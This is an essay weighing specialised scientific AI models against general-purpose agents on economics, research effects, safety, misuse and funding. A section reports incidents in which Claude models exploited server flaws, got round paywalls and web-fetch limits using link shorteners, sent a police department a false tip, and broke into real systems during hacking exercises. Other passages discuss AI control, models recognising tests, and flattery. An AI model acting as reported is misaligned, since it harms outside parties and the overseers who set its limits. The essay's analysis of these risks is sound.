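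That share falls as the machines improve, because more of the money must go to tasks only people can do. Making AI better at the same tasks therefore brings less and less, while extending it to new tasks sustains the gains. This weakens the case for specialised models, which usually do a single task extremely well. A general-purpose agent that is merely adequate at many tasks might do more for the project as a whole, unless the specialised model removes the slowest step. AlphaFold sometimes does, since measuring one protein structure experimentally can take years.

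Other bottlenecks come after the research. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, notes that economies have already added a great many researchers and argues that new ideas will still face barriers to implementation. Clinical trials are the obvious example in medicine.

### What happens when AI replaces older methods

The effect of AI varies widely between fields. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) collects 2,507 cases from 268 papers in which researchers tried AI and another method on the same problem. The papers cover 27 disciplines and appeared between 2000 and early 2025. The other method was sometimes traditional statistics, such as a regression, and sometimes scientific computing, such as a simulation that solves physical equations.

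| Result of switching to AI | Replacing statistics | Replacing scientific computing |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate and cheaper to run | 13.9% | 41.1% |
| More accurate but more expensive | 59.6% | 6.7% |
| Less accurate but cheaper | 2.8% | 44.8% |
| Less accurate and more expensive | 23.6% | 7.4% |

Where the papers gave figures, AI needed about ten times as much computing as statistical methods but about 1/600 as much as scientific computing. The two fields examined here fit this pattern. In weather forecasting, the alternative to AI is a simulation that needs a supercomputer, so switching to AI can save a great deal of computing. In biology, the alternative is mostly statistical methods that already need little computing. Manso and colleagues found that AI both performed better and used less computing in 38% of the comparisons in earth and space sciences, but in only 8% of those in the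 life sciences.

The type of method AI replaces does not explain the whole gap. Even compared only with statistical methods, AI was both better and cheaper less than half as often in the life sciences as in all fields together. Some kinds of data may be easier for neural networks to learn from.

AI has kept gaining on scientific computing, but much less on statistics. It was both better and cheaper than scientific computing in 22% of cases before 2012 and in 50% from 2020 to 2024. The comparison with statistics has barely changed for nearly a decade, and AI still does worse at a higher cost in almost a quarter of cases.

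These results may flatter AI, since researchers who introduce a new method have a reason to publish the comparisons it wins. Only about half of the comparisons included figures for the computing used. Manso and colleagues measured accuracy and computing, not whether anyone used the time and money saved to make a discovery. A simulation that needs 600 times less computing could let scientists explore questions that were too expensive before, or it could just reduce their electricity bill.

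### Does AI narrow the questions scientists ask?

If scientists all use AI on the same few problems, they may make quick progress now and have less to build on later. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for signs of this in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. They used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers whose authors had used AI.

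Individual scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations, and led their first project more than a year earlier. To measure the range of topics, the researchers mapped each paper to a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together. A batch of papers that used AI covered a 4.6% smaller range than a batch of the same size that did not. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that they weren't forming a connected new field.

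Part of the reason seems to be that AI is easiest to use on subjects that already have a lot of data, so scientists gather around those subjects. Hao and colleagues worry that this favours solving known problems over finding new ones.

However, 4.6% is a small difference, and it does not mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that much. AI papers made up less than 1% of the total. If scientists wrote them in addition to their other work, the overall range of topics could have grown. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and most of their evidence comes from before chatbots became common.

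Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from over a million papers. They counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and widely cited. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the most creative tenth, a large difference given that only 10% of all papers are in that group. This is also a correlation, and AI papers may attract citations partly because AI is fashionable.

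The two studies can both be right, because a thousand papers may each combine ideas in an unusual way and still be about the same few subjects. Ding and colleagues also found that scientists who applied existing AI tools mostly produced new combinations of old ideas. Those who adapted a model to their own field's problems were more likely to introduce new concepts, and their papers had the most impact. AlphaFold is also encouraging, since biologists as a whole turned to neglected proteins after its release.

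### Research or ordinary work?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will create more value by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research and development (R&D). They name Hassabis among those who disagree.

Their first argument is historical. Output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private R&D and estimate that public R&D added about the same, which together make up roughly a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour, so there is far more ordinary work for AI to take over.

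Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research before other work. An official survey of occupations lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. They judged that AI could do only six of them by reasoning and writing alone, and only one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. By the time AI can do all these tasks, they argue, it will already be able to do most other jobs.

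The historical figures are open to dispute. Erdil and Barnett accept that R&D may have benefits that such data don't capture. If all productivity growth is credited to research, as Bloom and colleagues do, a 1% increase in R&D raises output by about 0.3%. That is half the effect of 1% more labour, rather than the fifth that Erdil and Barnett prefer. Acharya, Shao and Xu found that companies that had adopted AI spent more on R&D and became more productive, while their operating costs did not change significantly. That looks more like innovation than like replacing workers to save money, although companies that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in other ways.

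*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, focuses on AI research. AI companies may automate this work early because their researchers are expensive, few regulations stand in the way, and the companies know this job better than any other. Research also tolerates failure better than a job like surgery, which has to be done reliably every time, because a researcher with one brilliant idea and nine bad ones can still do very well.

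A reader commenting on the reply makes a more basic objection, that a cure for cancer is probably worth much less to the economy than to humanity. People care about living longer and suffering less even when it adds nothing to output. This matters for the choice between the two kinds of AI because supporters of specialised models expect the most from them in medicine. Erdil and Barnett make a good case that a world with only scientific tools would give up a lot of income, but they do not show that it would give up more of what people value.

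Events since then support both sides. General-purpose models solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 without first taking over most ordinary jobs, so AI did contribute early to at least one kind of research. But mathematics consists almost entirely of the reasoning that Erdil and Barnett expected AI to be good at, and progress in biology has been much slower.

### How general models compound

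General-purpose models could compound in a way that specialised ones cannot, by improving AI itself. A better AlphaFold helps structural biologists but does not increase their number. An improved general-purpose model, however, may be able to do some of the work of AI researchers, who can then build a still better one. In the growth equation, knowledge (*A*) then increases research effort (*S*), which increases knowledge further.

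Suppose the number of chips stays the same, and *S* rises in proportion to *A* because more efficient software allows those chips to run more AI researchers. We can then replace *S* with *A* multiplied by a constant, *k*:

growth rate = θ k^λ A^(λ + φ − 1)

Growth speeds up if λ + φ is greater than 1, or equivalently if λ / (1 − φ) is greater than 1. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort, and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) explains that it is central to the long-run behaviour of such models. With Charles Jones's figures and λ set to 1, the ratio is 5 for computer chips but only a third for the US economy as a whole. A loop with returns like those for chips would accelerate, while one with returns like those for the whole economy would slow down.

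Earlier work by Epoch AI found that progress in AI software was about as likely as not to accelerate if it depended only on researchers' effort. Erdil and Barnett think it also depends on computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas. They calculate that if replacing experiments with thought is as hard as replacing equipment with labour in American manufacturing, the loop would end before software became ten times as efficient. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of how hard it is to replace experiments with thought in AI research.

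Even a feedback loop that eventually stops could matter more than a one-time gain from a specialised tool. If software became five times as efficient, the same chips could run five times as many agents in every field where agents are useful. Specialised models would probably benefit from some of the improvements too, since they have used ideas from general AI before.

More chips could keep the loop going for longer. The reply to Erdil and Barnett points out that AI might also speed up chip research, which would give AI researchers more computing power for their experiments. Erdil and Barnett agree that AI could help with the supply of chips, but only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor industry and probably well beyond it. Factories and power stations take years to build, so this part of the loop would progress much more slowly than the software part.

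## Are specialised scientific models safer than general-purpose ones?

The case for putting science first also depends on specialised models being safer to build than general-purpose ones. This claim is easier to defend for a model that forecasts the weather than for one that generates DNA sequences.

### Why a weather model is easy to control

The safety argument for a model like WeatherNext has four premises:

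1. It has a fixed kind of output. It produces maps of wind, temperature and other variables, and it cannot produce an email or a computer program.

2. It pursues no goal in the world. It does not favour one kind of weather over another.

3. It takes no actions. A forecast changes nothing until a person or another program uses it.

4. People can check it against measurements, and they get new ones every day.

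If the first three hold, it is hard to see how the model could escape human control. The fourth means people should find its faults quickly.

The second premise needs some defence, because training does give the model a target, which is low forecast error. In principle, a system could reduce its error either by predicting the world better or by making the world easier to predict. But WeatherNext learned from an archive of past weather, which its forecasts could not change, so training could reward only accuracy. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but not a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities.

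It also helps that forecasts don't affect the weather, whereas a prediction about an election can change how people vote, so even an honest forecaster may influence the result.

On the fourth premise, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) explains why narrow systems are easier to check. Their developers have to define a correct answer before training can start, so they can calculate an error rate, and a finding about the system in one place is evidence about how it works elsewhere. A language model's written analysis has no predefined correct answer, and it can omit an important piece of evidence even if every fact in it is right. Even computer code, which is relatively easy to test, can pass its automatic checks and still be unfit for use.

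However, Relins and Birks study policing, where narrow systems for recognising faces and predicting reoffending have a poor record. Knowing a model's error rate does not stop people from using a bad model. The fourth premise is much weaker for genome models than for weather models, because years may pass before a laboratory tests a prediction about a rare variant.

### Tools, services and agents

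The idea that AI could be powerful without being an agent is older than today's models. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed a charity that wanted to give future AI systems safe goals. His review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, asked why such systems needed goals at all. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can reject that route, and the program has no goal that tricking the driver into accepting it would serve.

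Karnofsky described both a tool and an agent as first calculating which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool shows the user the calculation. If programmers can separate these steps, they can leave out the instruction to act. He thought even a general AI could run this way and be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe".

His tool AI was therefore not necessarily specialised. A chatbot that only answers questions is somewhat similar, although developers have usually trained the chatbot to produce answers that people like.

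In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford, suggested that very advanced AI might consist of many services, each with a limited task, such as translating a text, designing a component or checking somebody else's design. Some would develop new services. Together they could do almost anything, much as an economy can, without any one system having long-term plans of its own. AlphaFold and WeatherNext fit this description well. But Drexler did not think it removed the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his later comment that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated".

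The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), argues for closing off the path to AGI and building tools instead. He judges systems by how autonomous, general and capable they are. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he considers AI least worrying when it has only one of these properties, riskier with two, and unacceptable for now with all three at a high level. The first three examples below are his, and the last two apply his test to systems described earlier.

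| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that bids in auctions | Yes | No | No |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo | No | No | Yes |
| WeatherNext | No | No | Yes |
| Leading general-purpose agent | Increasingly | Yes | Yes |

Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous. He compares a tool to a chainsaw and an uncontrolled AGI to a pet tiger. For systems with some autonomy, he wants a guarantee, meaning a number for the chance of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers already provide such numbers in other safety-critical fields. The National Hurricane Center's records come fairly close to this for the accuracy of a forecasting model. Nobody can yet offer anything similar for an agent that may attempt any task on any website.

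### Broad knowledge without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no agency. Like a general-purpose model, and unlike a weather model, it would answer questions on any subject.

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, *affordances* are the actions a system can take, and *goal-directedness* is a tendency to prefer some outcomes to others. They believe a system needs all three to pose the main risks of people losing control of it. A specialised model is safe partly because it knows little. Scientist AI could know a great deal, but it would have no goals and could only give probabilities.

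The design has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that might explain the available evidence, and an *inference machine* uses them to estimate how likely an answer is. It averages over all the plausible theories instead of choosing one. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, and one puts the chance that a new chemical process will explode at 1% while the other puts it at 30%, the estimate is

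½ × 1% + ½ × 30% = 15.5%

An ordinary neural network might rely on the first theory alone and predict that the process is safe. If the laboratory's limit were 5%, Scientist AI's estimate would be a reason to stop.

The training data would need careful preparation too. A language model learns to continue what people write, and people sometimes lie or try to get their own way. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. Scientist AI would record that the company made the statement and treat the product's safety as a separate question.

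*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more mathematical argument. It requires that training never reward a prediction for what happens after somebody uses it. WeatherNext has this property because it learns about the past. The paper argues that a dangerous predictor would be very unlikely to arise by accident, because it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose a disaster required 20 particular errors, each with a one-in-ten chance of arising. If the errors were independent, all 20 would occur together once in 10²⁰ cases.

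That calculation is only an illustration, and it assumes that the errors are independent. If something in the training pushed them all in the same direction, the tiny probability would no longer apply. The paper's proof depends on assumptions about the training process and on how rare dangerous predictors are to begin with. The paper also specifies what data preparation must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method for it. The proposal is therefore still a research programme, unlike WeatherNext and AlphaFold, which already exist.

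Bengio and his colleagues do not cover two other dangers in their proof, honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. They accept in their 2025 paper that somebody could use Scientist AI to help design a weapon. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and having another program carry out the answers. Bengio's team proposes having a second copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer for harm, but says that laws and international agreements would also be necessary.

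### What Claude did on real websites

In 2026, Anthropic published several accounts of what can go wrong when a general-purpose model can act. One of them, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

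Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent one police department a tip about a homicide, falsely claiming, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

Anthropic considers the harm from these cases minimal, but it stopped giving Claude live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

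Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems on four occasions. The models were taking part in hacking exercises and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test had mistakenly connected them to the real internet. That excuses only some of what happened. When Anthropic altered one of the records to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely.

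The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the testers had allowed in ways that affected real people and organisations.

The exercise required Claude to break into a system, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models, so the 21% figure (9 / 43) doesn't measure how often Claude misbehaves in general. Anthropic also searched about 481 million records of Claude's activity and found nothing else as bad as the four break-ins, but in most of those records Claude had no opportunity to do anything similar, so this result isn't a failure rate either. Both figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in how serious the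 incidents appear, although it published one full transcript so that others could examine it.

In the four break-ins, Claude pursued an assigned goal past a limit that a careful person would have respected. It did not try to hide what it had done, work with other agents or pursue anything beyond the exercise, and in some cases it tried to stop. WeatherNext could not overstep a limit in this way, because it has no task to persist with and no means of reaching a website.

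The same persistence is useful elsewhere. In its prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture, OpenAI encouraged the model not to give up, and a coding agent that stopped at the first obstacle would repair very few programs. Developers have to teach agents when to work around an obstacle and when to stop, and they have not yet done so reliably.

These incidents involved agents. A chatbot that only replies to its users has fewer ways to cause harm, but it is still harder to trust than a weather model. When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, they reward it for how its words affect people. Bengio and colleagues link this to flattery, which can be harmful when a chatbot approves of a vulnerable person's dangerous plan.

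### Do tools turn into agents?

The best-known objection to tool AI is that agents will replace it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen gives two reasons to expect this.

One reason to build agents instead of tools is economic. People who use a map want to reach their destination, and would rather not drive at all. By Amdahl's law, a person who must approve each step limits how fast the whole system can run, so a trading firm that removes the person will outpace its rivals. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar point about AI companies, which are building agents because their customers want them.

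Branwen's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. It can also do everything a tool can, since it can answer a question without taking any other action. Branwen concludes that the best agent will always be at least as good as the best tool.

That conclusion holds only if the agent learns when not to act, as Branwen acknowledges. Claude's record on government websites suggests this is a lot to assume.

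*Tools want to become agents* adds the worry that when somebody asks a planning tool for the best way to achieve a goal, the best plan may be to let the tool run things, because it may be the most valuable resource available. This applies to a general planner but not to AlphaFold, which could not express such a plan in the coordinates of a protein.

Research systems offer a way to test the objection. King describes two that came out before the current generation of agents. ChemCrow connected a language model to specialist chemistry tools. Coscientist designed and carried out chemistry experiments using a language model that could search the internet, run code and operate automated laboratory equipment.

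In both cases, developers gave tools to an existing language model rather than turning the tools into agents. A program that predicts a property of a molecule has the same inputs and outputs whether a chemist or an agent runs it, and it is no more likely to develop plans of its own when an agent does. Branwen was right that people would want systems that act, but these systems use specialised models and have not made them obsolete.

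The argument about intelligence also works better in some fields than in others. A weather model would gain little from the ability to experiment, because nobody can rerun past weather under different conditions. Its developers have an enormous archive of past weather and a clear way to score forecasts, and training with these has been enough to beat the best physics models on most measures. In biology, choosing the next experiment is often the hardest part. King's robot scientist Eve screened possible drugs and used the results of each round to choose the next tests. There is therefore more to gain from giving a biological model some control over a laboratory, and more pressure to do it.

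A system that includes a safe component may still be unsafe. If an agent uses a protein model to choose a molecule and then orders a robot to make it, the system as a whole has goals and can act. King warns that such systems could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. Getting the safety benefits of a specialised model therefore requires controlling which systems can use it, as well as what it can do.

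Karnofsky anticipated part of this. He accepted that people might build agents to gain power over their rivals, and thought security measures should be used to stop them. That may be right, but it means tool AI is safe only if somebody can prevent others from building agents.

### Dangers that need no goals

Specialised models do much less well on *dual use* than on control. A tool or finding is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A model that designs proteins can be dangerous even if it has no goals of its own, because a user can apply it to harmful ones.

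In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using genomic language models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Mixtures of these viruses could kill bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. Doctors already use bacteriophages against some infections that antibiotics cannot cure, so designed bacteriophages could become an important treatment.

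Bacteriophages do not infect people, and the researchers based their designs on one that scientists have studied for decades. But the experiment showed that a model can write a complete, working genome, so it is reasonable to ask what would happen if somebody tried the same with a virus that makes people ill.

The developers of Evo 2 had considered this. They trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants, and found that it did poorly on such viruses. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the model less useful to people who study those viruses to develop vaccines. It may also not last, because anyone can download Evo 2 and its developers cannot control how others modify it. Aguirre expects people to be able to remove the built-in safety measures of any powerful model released this way, and would restrict what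 developers can publish.

Experts disagree about how much risk biological models add. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink separated two effects. Chatbots might increase the number of potential attackers by explaining the science and helping to fix problems, so that more people could do what experts can already do. Biological design tools might increase the worst harm that an expert could cause.

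*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a US National Academies report, was fairly reassuring about design tools. It found that existing tools could design simple things such as toxins but not an entirely new virus, and that the data needed to train a model to design one did not exist. The bacteriophage result came six months later. It suggests that such conclusions need frequent review, though it does not refute the report, since the designs started from a known virus and infect only bacteria.

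Later in 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe assessed 57 leading biological tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. They put 13 in the category that most needed action, and eight of those were fully open for anyone to use.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new general-purpose models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The report also notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. Developers of weather or protein models do not have this problem.

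In one respect, though, general-purpose models are easier to protect. The leading ones run on their companies' own computers, so a company can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns, close an account or fix a fault for everybody at once. Nobody can do any of this with a biological model that scientists download. But free release also made AlphaFold so valuable to research, which means that safety and wide benefit conflict for biological models in a way they don't for weather models.

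Some safeguards do not depend on the model. A digital design cannot infect anybody until a laboratory turns it into physical DNA, and many DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. The experimental work also still takes skill, equipment and time. These requirements limit how much AI can speed up medical research, but they also give some protection against misuse, which automated laboratories would weaken.

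### Different answers for weather and genomics

The third kind of risk, after loss of control and misuse, is error in use, where somebody trusts a wrong answer or trusts a right one too much. No specialised model avoids this. Branwen points out that people check a tool less as they come to rely on it, like drivers who follow satnav without looking at road signs, and can lose the skill to check it at all.

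AI weather models also carry a risk of shared mistakes. If dozens of countries adopt the same free model because they cannot afford their own, a single fault could spoil all their forecasts at once. This is most likely during an event unlike anything in the training data, which is also when accurate warnings would matter most. Running physics-based models alongside, as ECMWF and NOAA do, gives some protection because the two kinds of model are unlikely to fail in the same way.

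Errors in genomics usually affect fewer people at a time than errors in weather forecasting, but they take longer to find. A forecaster knows within days whether a warning was right. If a doctor wrongly dismisses a genetic variant because a model gave it a low score, the doctor and the patient may never find out.

The table gives a rough judgement of each risk. It separates genome models that only score variants from biological models that generate new sequences.

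| | Loss of control | Misuse | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather models | Very low | Low | Moderate, but quick to detect |
| Models that score variants | Very low | Fairly low | Moderate and slow to detect |
| Models that design proteins or genomes | Very low, unless an agent runs them | Possibly severe | Limited by laboratory tests |
| General-purpose agents | Real, with little harm so far | Possibly severe | Varied and hard to measure |

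The safety claim holds up well for weather models. A forecast could help an army plan an attack, but armies already have forecasts, and a better one would mostly help people get out of the way of storms. The remaining risk is forecast error, which weather services have been measuring for decades.

In genomics, a specialised model's safety depends on what it does. AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense estimate the effects of genetic changes that somebody else has proposed, and their main danger is a mistaken diagnosis. Models that generate new sequences are no more likely to escape human control, but the worst misuse of one could kill far more people than anything Claude did on a government website. Specialisation offers little protection against such misuse, since the danger comes from the specialised skill itself.

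## Can scientific AI be put first, and would that reduce risk?

Even if specialised models are useful and mostly safe, spending more on them may not make the world safer. If a government pays for a better weather model and the chatbot companies carry on as before, people get better forecasts but the risk from general-purpose AI stays the same. A science-first policy reduces that risk only if it slows the development of general-purpose AI or produces something that protects people from it.

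### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *differential technological development* for speeding up protective or low-risk technologies relative to dangerous ones. The order in which technologies arrive matters even if a dangerous one will arrive eventually. A vaccine against an engineered virus does far more good if it is ready a year before somebody can make the virus than a year after.

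*Differential technology development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, names three kinds of technology worth speeding up. In the case of climate change, wind power is a *substitute* because it does the same job as coal with less harm. Equipment that captures carbon from a coal plant is a *safety* technology, and a flood barrier is a *defensive* one.

Specialised scientific models don't fit these categories very well when the danger is general-purpose AI. AlphaFold is not a substitute for a chatbot, because scientists use the two for different tasks. If they are complements, as Google's study of scientists concluded, a better protein model could increase demand for agents. WeatherNext is defensive, but it protects people from storms rather than from AI. A model that helped laboratories develop vaccines quickly would fit the defensive category better, because it would protect people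 if somebody used AI to design a virus.

The approach also requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, the journal version of the paper, that both are sometimes possible. The earlier version adds that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely, which matters because general-purpose models are already widespread. Foresight seems especially difficult in biology, where the US National Academies' fairly reassuring 2025 judgement about virus design needed re-examining within six months.

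### Buterin's defensive version

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a version in which people build technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving more power to a central authority. He calls it d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, 2025). Fortune (2023) describes his first essay on the subject as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

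His main example is an imaginary pandemic in 2042. In it, wastewater monitoring has already stopped two outbreaks. This time, people carry air testers that can detect the new virus after a software update, most buildings filter their air, and laboratories publish open instructions for making a vaccine. About 60% of people follow their tester's prompts to wear a mask or stay at home, and the outbreak ends within two months.

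For example, suppose that with the air filters running, each infected person would infect two others. If 60% of people reliably avoid infection, each case leads to 0.8 new ones (2 × 0.4), so the outbreak shrinks.

Buterin wants defences that work even if the people in charge are incompetent or malicious. That is a good argument for giving away weather models, but a weaker one for giving away models that design genomes, because these can help attackers as well as defenders.

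He recommends building AI tools rather than highly autonomous agents. But he takes seriously AI safety researchers' objection that speeding up good technologies might be enough if dangerous AI were fifty years away, but not if it were three to six. He also thinks that holding a technology back is unstable, because whoever secretly continues will get ahead.

### When moving money lowers risk

Suppose an AI company moves some of its budget from general-purpose models to scientific ones. Three things determine whether this lowers risk: how much of the abandoned work rivals take over, how much the scientific work itself helps general-purpose AI, and how dangerous the scientific work is. The first two give the net cut in general-purpose development:

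net cut = *M* × (1 − *r* − *f*)

Here *M* is the money moved, *r* is the share of the abandoned work that rivals replace, and *f* is the share of the scientific spending that ends up advancing general-purpose models. If a company moves $1 billion and rivals replace 90% of the abandoned work, the cut is $100 million, provided none of the scientific spending advances general-purpose models.

| Share replaced by rivals | Share that feeds general AI | Net cut from moving $1 billion |
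|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | $100 million |
| 90% | 5% | $50 million |
| 90% | 10% | None |
| 30% | 5% | $650 million |

The feedback into general AI is probably small for a model like WeatherNext, which has drawn on general AI more than it has contributed to it. It would be much larger for a system that automates research, because AI companies could use the same system to improve their own models.

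The third consideration is how dangerous the scientific work is. A net cut of $100 million in general-purpose work would reduce overall risk only if the new $1 billion of scientific work is less than a tenth as dangerous per dollar. A weather model easily meets that standard, but a model that designs viral genomes may not.

Work that actively protects people can lower risk even if rivals do all the general-purpose work that a developer gives up. This is the best reason to prefer Buterin's version to a general preference for science. It also applies to governments, which mostly fund science with money that would never have gone to chatbots. Because this spending doesn't reduce general-purpose development, it lowers the risk from general AI only if it pays for some kind of protection.

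Nobody knows the replacement rate, but a recent example suggests that 90% is plausible. In November 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay. Rivals explain only part of this small effect, since Anthropic's own smaller-scale research also continues. The estimate comes from a model rather than from observation.

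The replacement rate also depends on what the company gives up. Rivals can buy the chips it doesn't buy, but if it moves a rare expert to scientific work, they may have nobody equally good to hire. A rule that covers every company would lower the rate further, so the last row of the table uses 30%.

### How many more AlphaFolds are there?

A science-first policy also needs enough suitable problems. Hassabis's three conditions include enough data and a clear measure of success. Cao Yuan, the former DeepMind scientist whose interview Huxiu published, adds that people must be able to check the answers quickly. A programmer can run new code in seconds, but a drug company may not know how well a medicine works until it is on the market. A single fusion experiment can cost so much that nobody wants to work by trial and error.

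The table gives a rough judgement of some candidate fields.

| Problem | Data | Measure of success | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall and floods | Long records in some countries, few in others | Forecast error | Cheap, within days |
| RNA structure | Too few measured structures | Match with the measured shape | Slow and expensive |
| New materials | Growing | Whether the material forms and has the right properties | Faster with robots |
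| Fusion reactors | Simulations and a few machines | A stable, hot plasma | Extremely expensive |
| Differences in gene activity between people | Samples from only a few thousand donors | Match with measured activity | Moderately expensive |
| Whether a drug helps patients | Scarce and often private | Patients' health | Takes years |

Rainfall looks like the easiest next step, although poor countries would need more rain gauges and radar. Predicting RNA structures is the closest parallel to AlphaFold's work on proteins, because RNA molecules also fold into shapes that affect what they do. However, laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) includes a project, led by the University of California San Diego, to make the database of RNA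 structures five times as large. The researchers hope that models trained on it will help engineer hardier crops and useful microbes.

Materials science shows how automation could help fill such gaps. Cao says research on AI for science would become a matter of generating data if laboratories could get one experimental result a minute. He describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that worked with DeepMind. It ran 353 experiments in 17 days and made 36 of its 57 target materials. That is about one experiment every 70 minutes, which is very fast for a laboratory but 70 times slower than Cao's ideal.

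Data on this scale can cost far more than the model. AlphaFold learned from an archive that would cost about $13 billion to replace, at $100,000 a structure. At that price, $5 billion would buy 50,000 new structures, well under half the number AlphaFold learned from. Other kinds of data are cheaper, and a new model may need fewer examples if it can build on an existing one. Even so, the number of future systems like AlphaFold probably depends more on how much scientists can measure than on how many models companies are willing to train.

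Models of how cells respond to genetic changes show that more data is not always enough. In that field, a better test might help more than another large dataset.

### What governments and companies spend

The largest public programme of this kind is the US Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says the programme aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, which requires growth of about 7% a year. By the measure Bloom and colleagues used, research productivity has been falling by about 5% a year in several fields, so Genesis would have to turn that decline into growth.

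In July 2026, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the mission (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). They chose 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, fewer than 6%. This suggests that scientists have many ideas for using AI, though few are likely to be as good as AlphaFold. In October, the Department of Energy, which leads the mission, awarded another $159 million to 12 of the more advanced projects, an average of about $13 million each. That brought the number of projects in the first year to 297.

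Companies spend far more. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending between them that year. Even if the American agencies spent their entire $5 billion in one year, it would equal about two and a half days of that spending. The comparison is rough, because capital spending includes warehouses as well as data centres, and scientists use some of the data centres. But a public programme of this size cannot outbid the companies for chips or people.

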